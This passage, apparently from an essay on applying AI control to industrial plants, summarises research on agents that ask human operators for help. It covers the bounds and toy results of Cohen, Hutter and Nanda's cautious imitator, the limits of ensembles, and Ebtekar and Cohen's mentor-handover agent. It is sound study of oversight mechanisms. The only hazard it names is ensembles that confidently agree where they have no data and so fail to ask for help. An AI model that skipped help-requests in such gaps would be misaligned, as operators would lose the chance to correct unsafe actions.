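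The guarantee depends on α, which sets how unlikely a model must be before the imitator drops it. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight *w*, the imitator keeps it forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. For a true model that starts with a weight of one in a million, α = 10⁻⁸ gives a probability of at least 99%.

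Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at each step and |𝒜| is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^{\,3}\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The sum has a finite limit, so the probability of asking must fall toward zero. In practice, the limit can be too large to be useful. With three actions and the values above, it is about 7 × 10³¹, so the imitator could ask every minute for far longer than the age of the universe. They call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

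Their toy example went much better. An imitator chose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency. It considered about half a million possible models of the human agent, which included the true model by design. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. That was about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps per run that required a recommendation.

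Nobody knows how to run the method on a realistic problem. The calculation is intractable for a rich set of models, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a reference for reinforcement learning. They suggest that an ensemble of imitators might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Results from Rudner and colleagues support this caution, because their ensembles did not fully prevent the collapse in spread. The networks can therefore agree confidently where they have no data, and an imitator that used disagreement to decide when to ask for help wouldn't ask there.

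Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also acknowledge that any computer model of a person will be at least slightly wrong, so the assumption that the true model is among the candidates will often fail. In a plant, even a model that correctly predicts what operators do from the instrument readings would omit the pump noise.

### Handing the decision back

A language model can stop and wait for an answer, but a reactor keeps running while its controller waits for help. The controller still has to set the valve until the operator responds. Holding the last setting is also an action, and during an upset it may be one that no operator would choose. The plant needs a fallback that is safe for as long as a reply might take, in addition to the separate interlocks described earlier.

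The operator also has to be present, understand how the plant reached its current condition and know a safe action. A controller that made one decision a minute and asked for help at the toy example's average rate would interrupt the operator about 57 times a day. Requests would probably cluster during start-ups and upsets, when operators are busiest. Operators who had handed over routine control might also be out of practice.

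Clustering helps because one long request is easier to handle than many scattered ones. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a method by Hoque and colleagues that starts asking a person questions when the estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. The person answers more questions but is interrupted less often.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, without a KL penalty. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assumes that a large loss is possible. After a long period of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. A mentor takes over if the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them.

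Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time. They also prove that the agent's own optimizing policy never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. Both results concern an idealized agent that no computer could run exactly.

The mentors' share of the work falls toward zero, but slowly. Under the theorem's schedule, the chance of starting a random handover at step *t* is *t*^(−1/3), and each handover lasts ln *t* / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. In a plant with one decision a minute and a discount of 1% a minute, after a million minutes (nearly two years) a handover would start about once in every 100 minutes of automatic control and last about 230 minutes, so operators would still be running the plant about 70% of the time.
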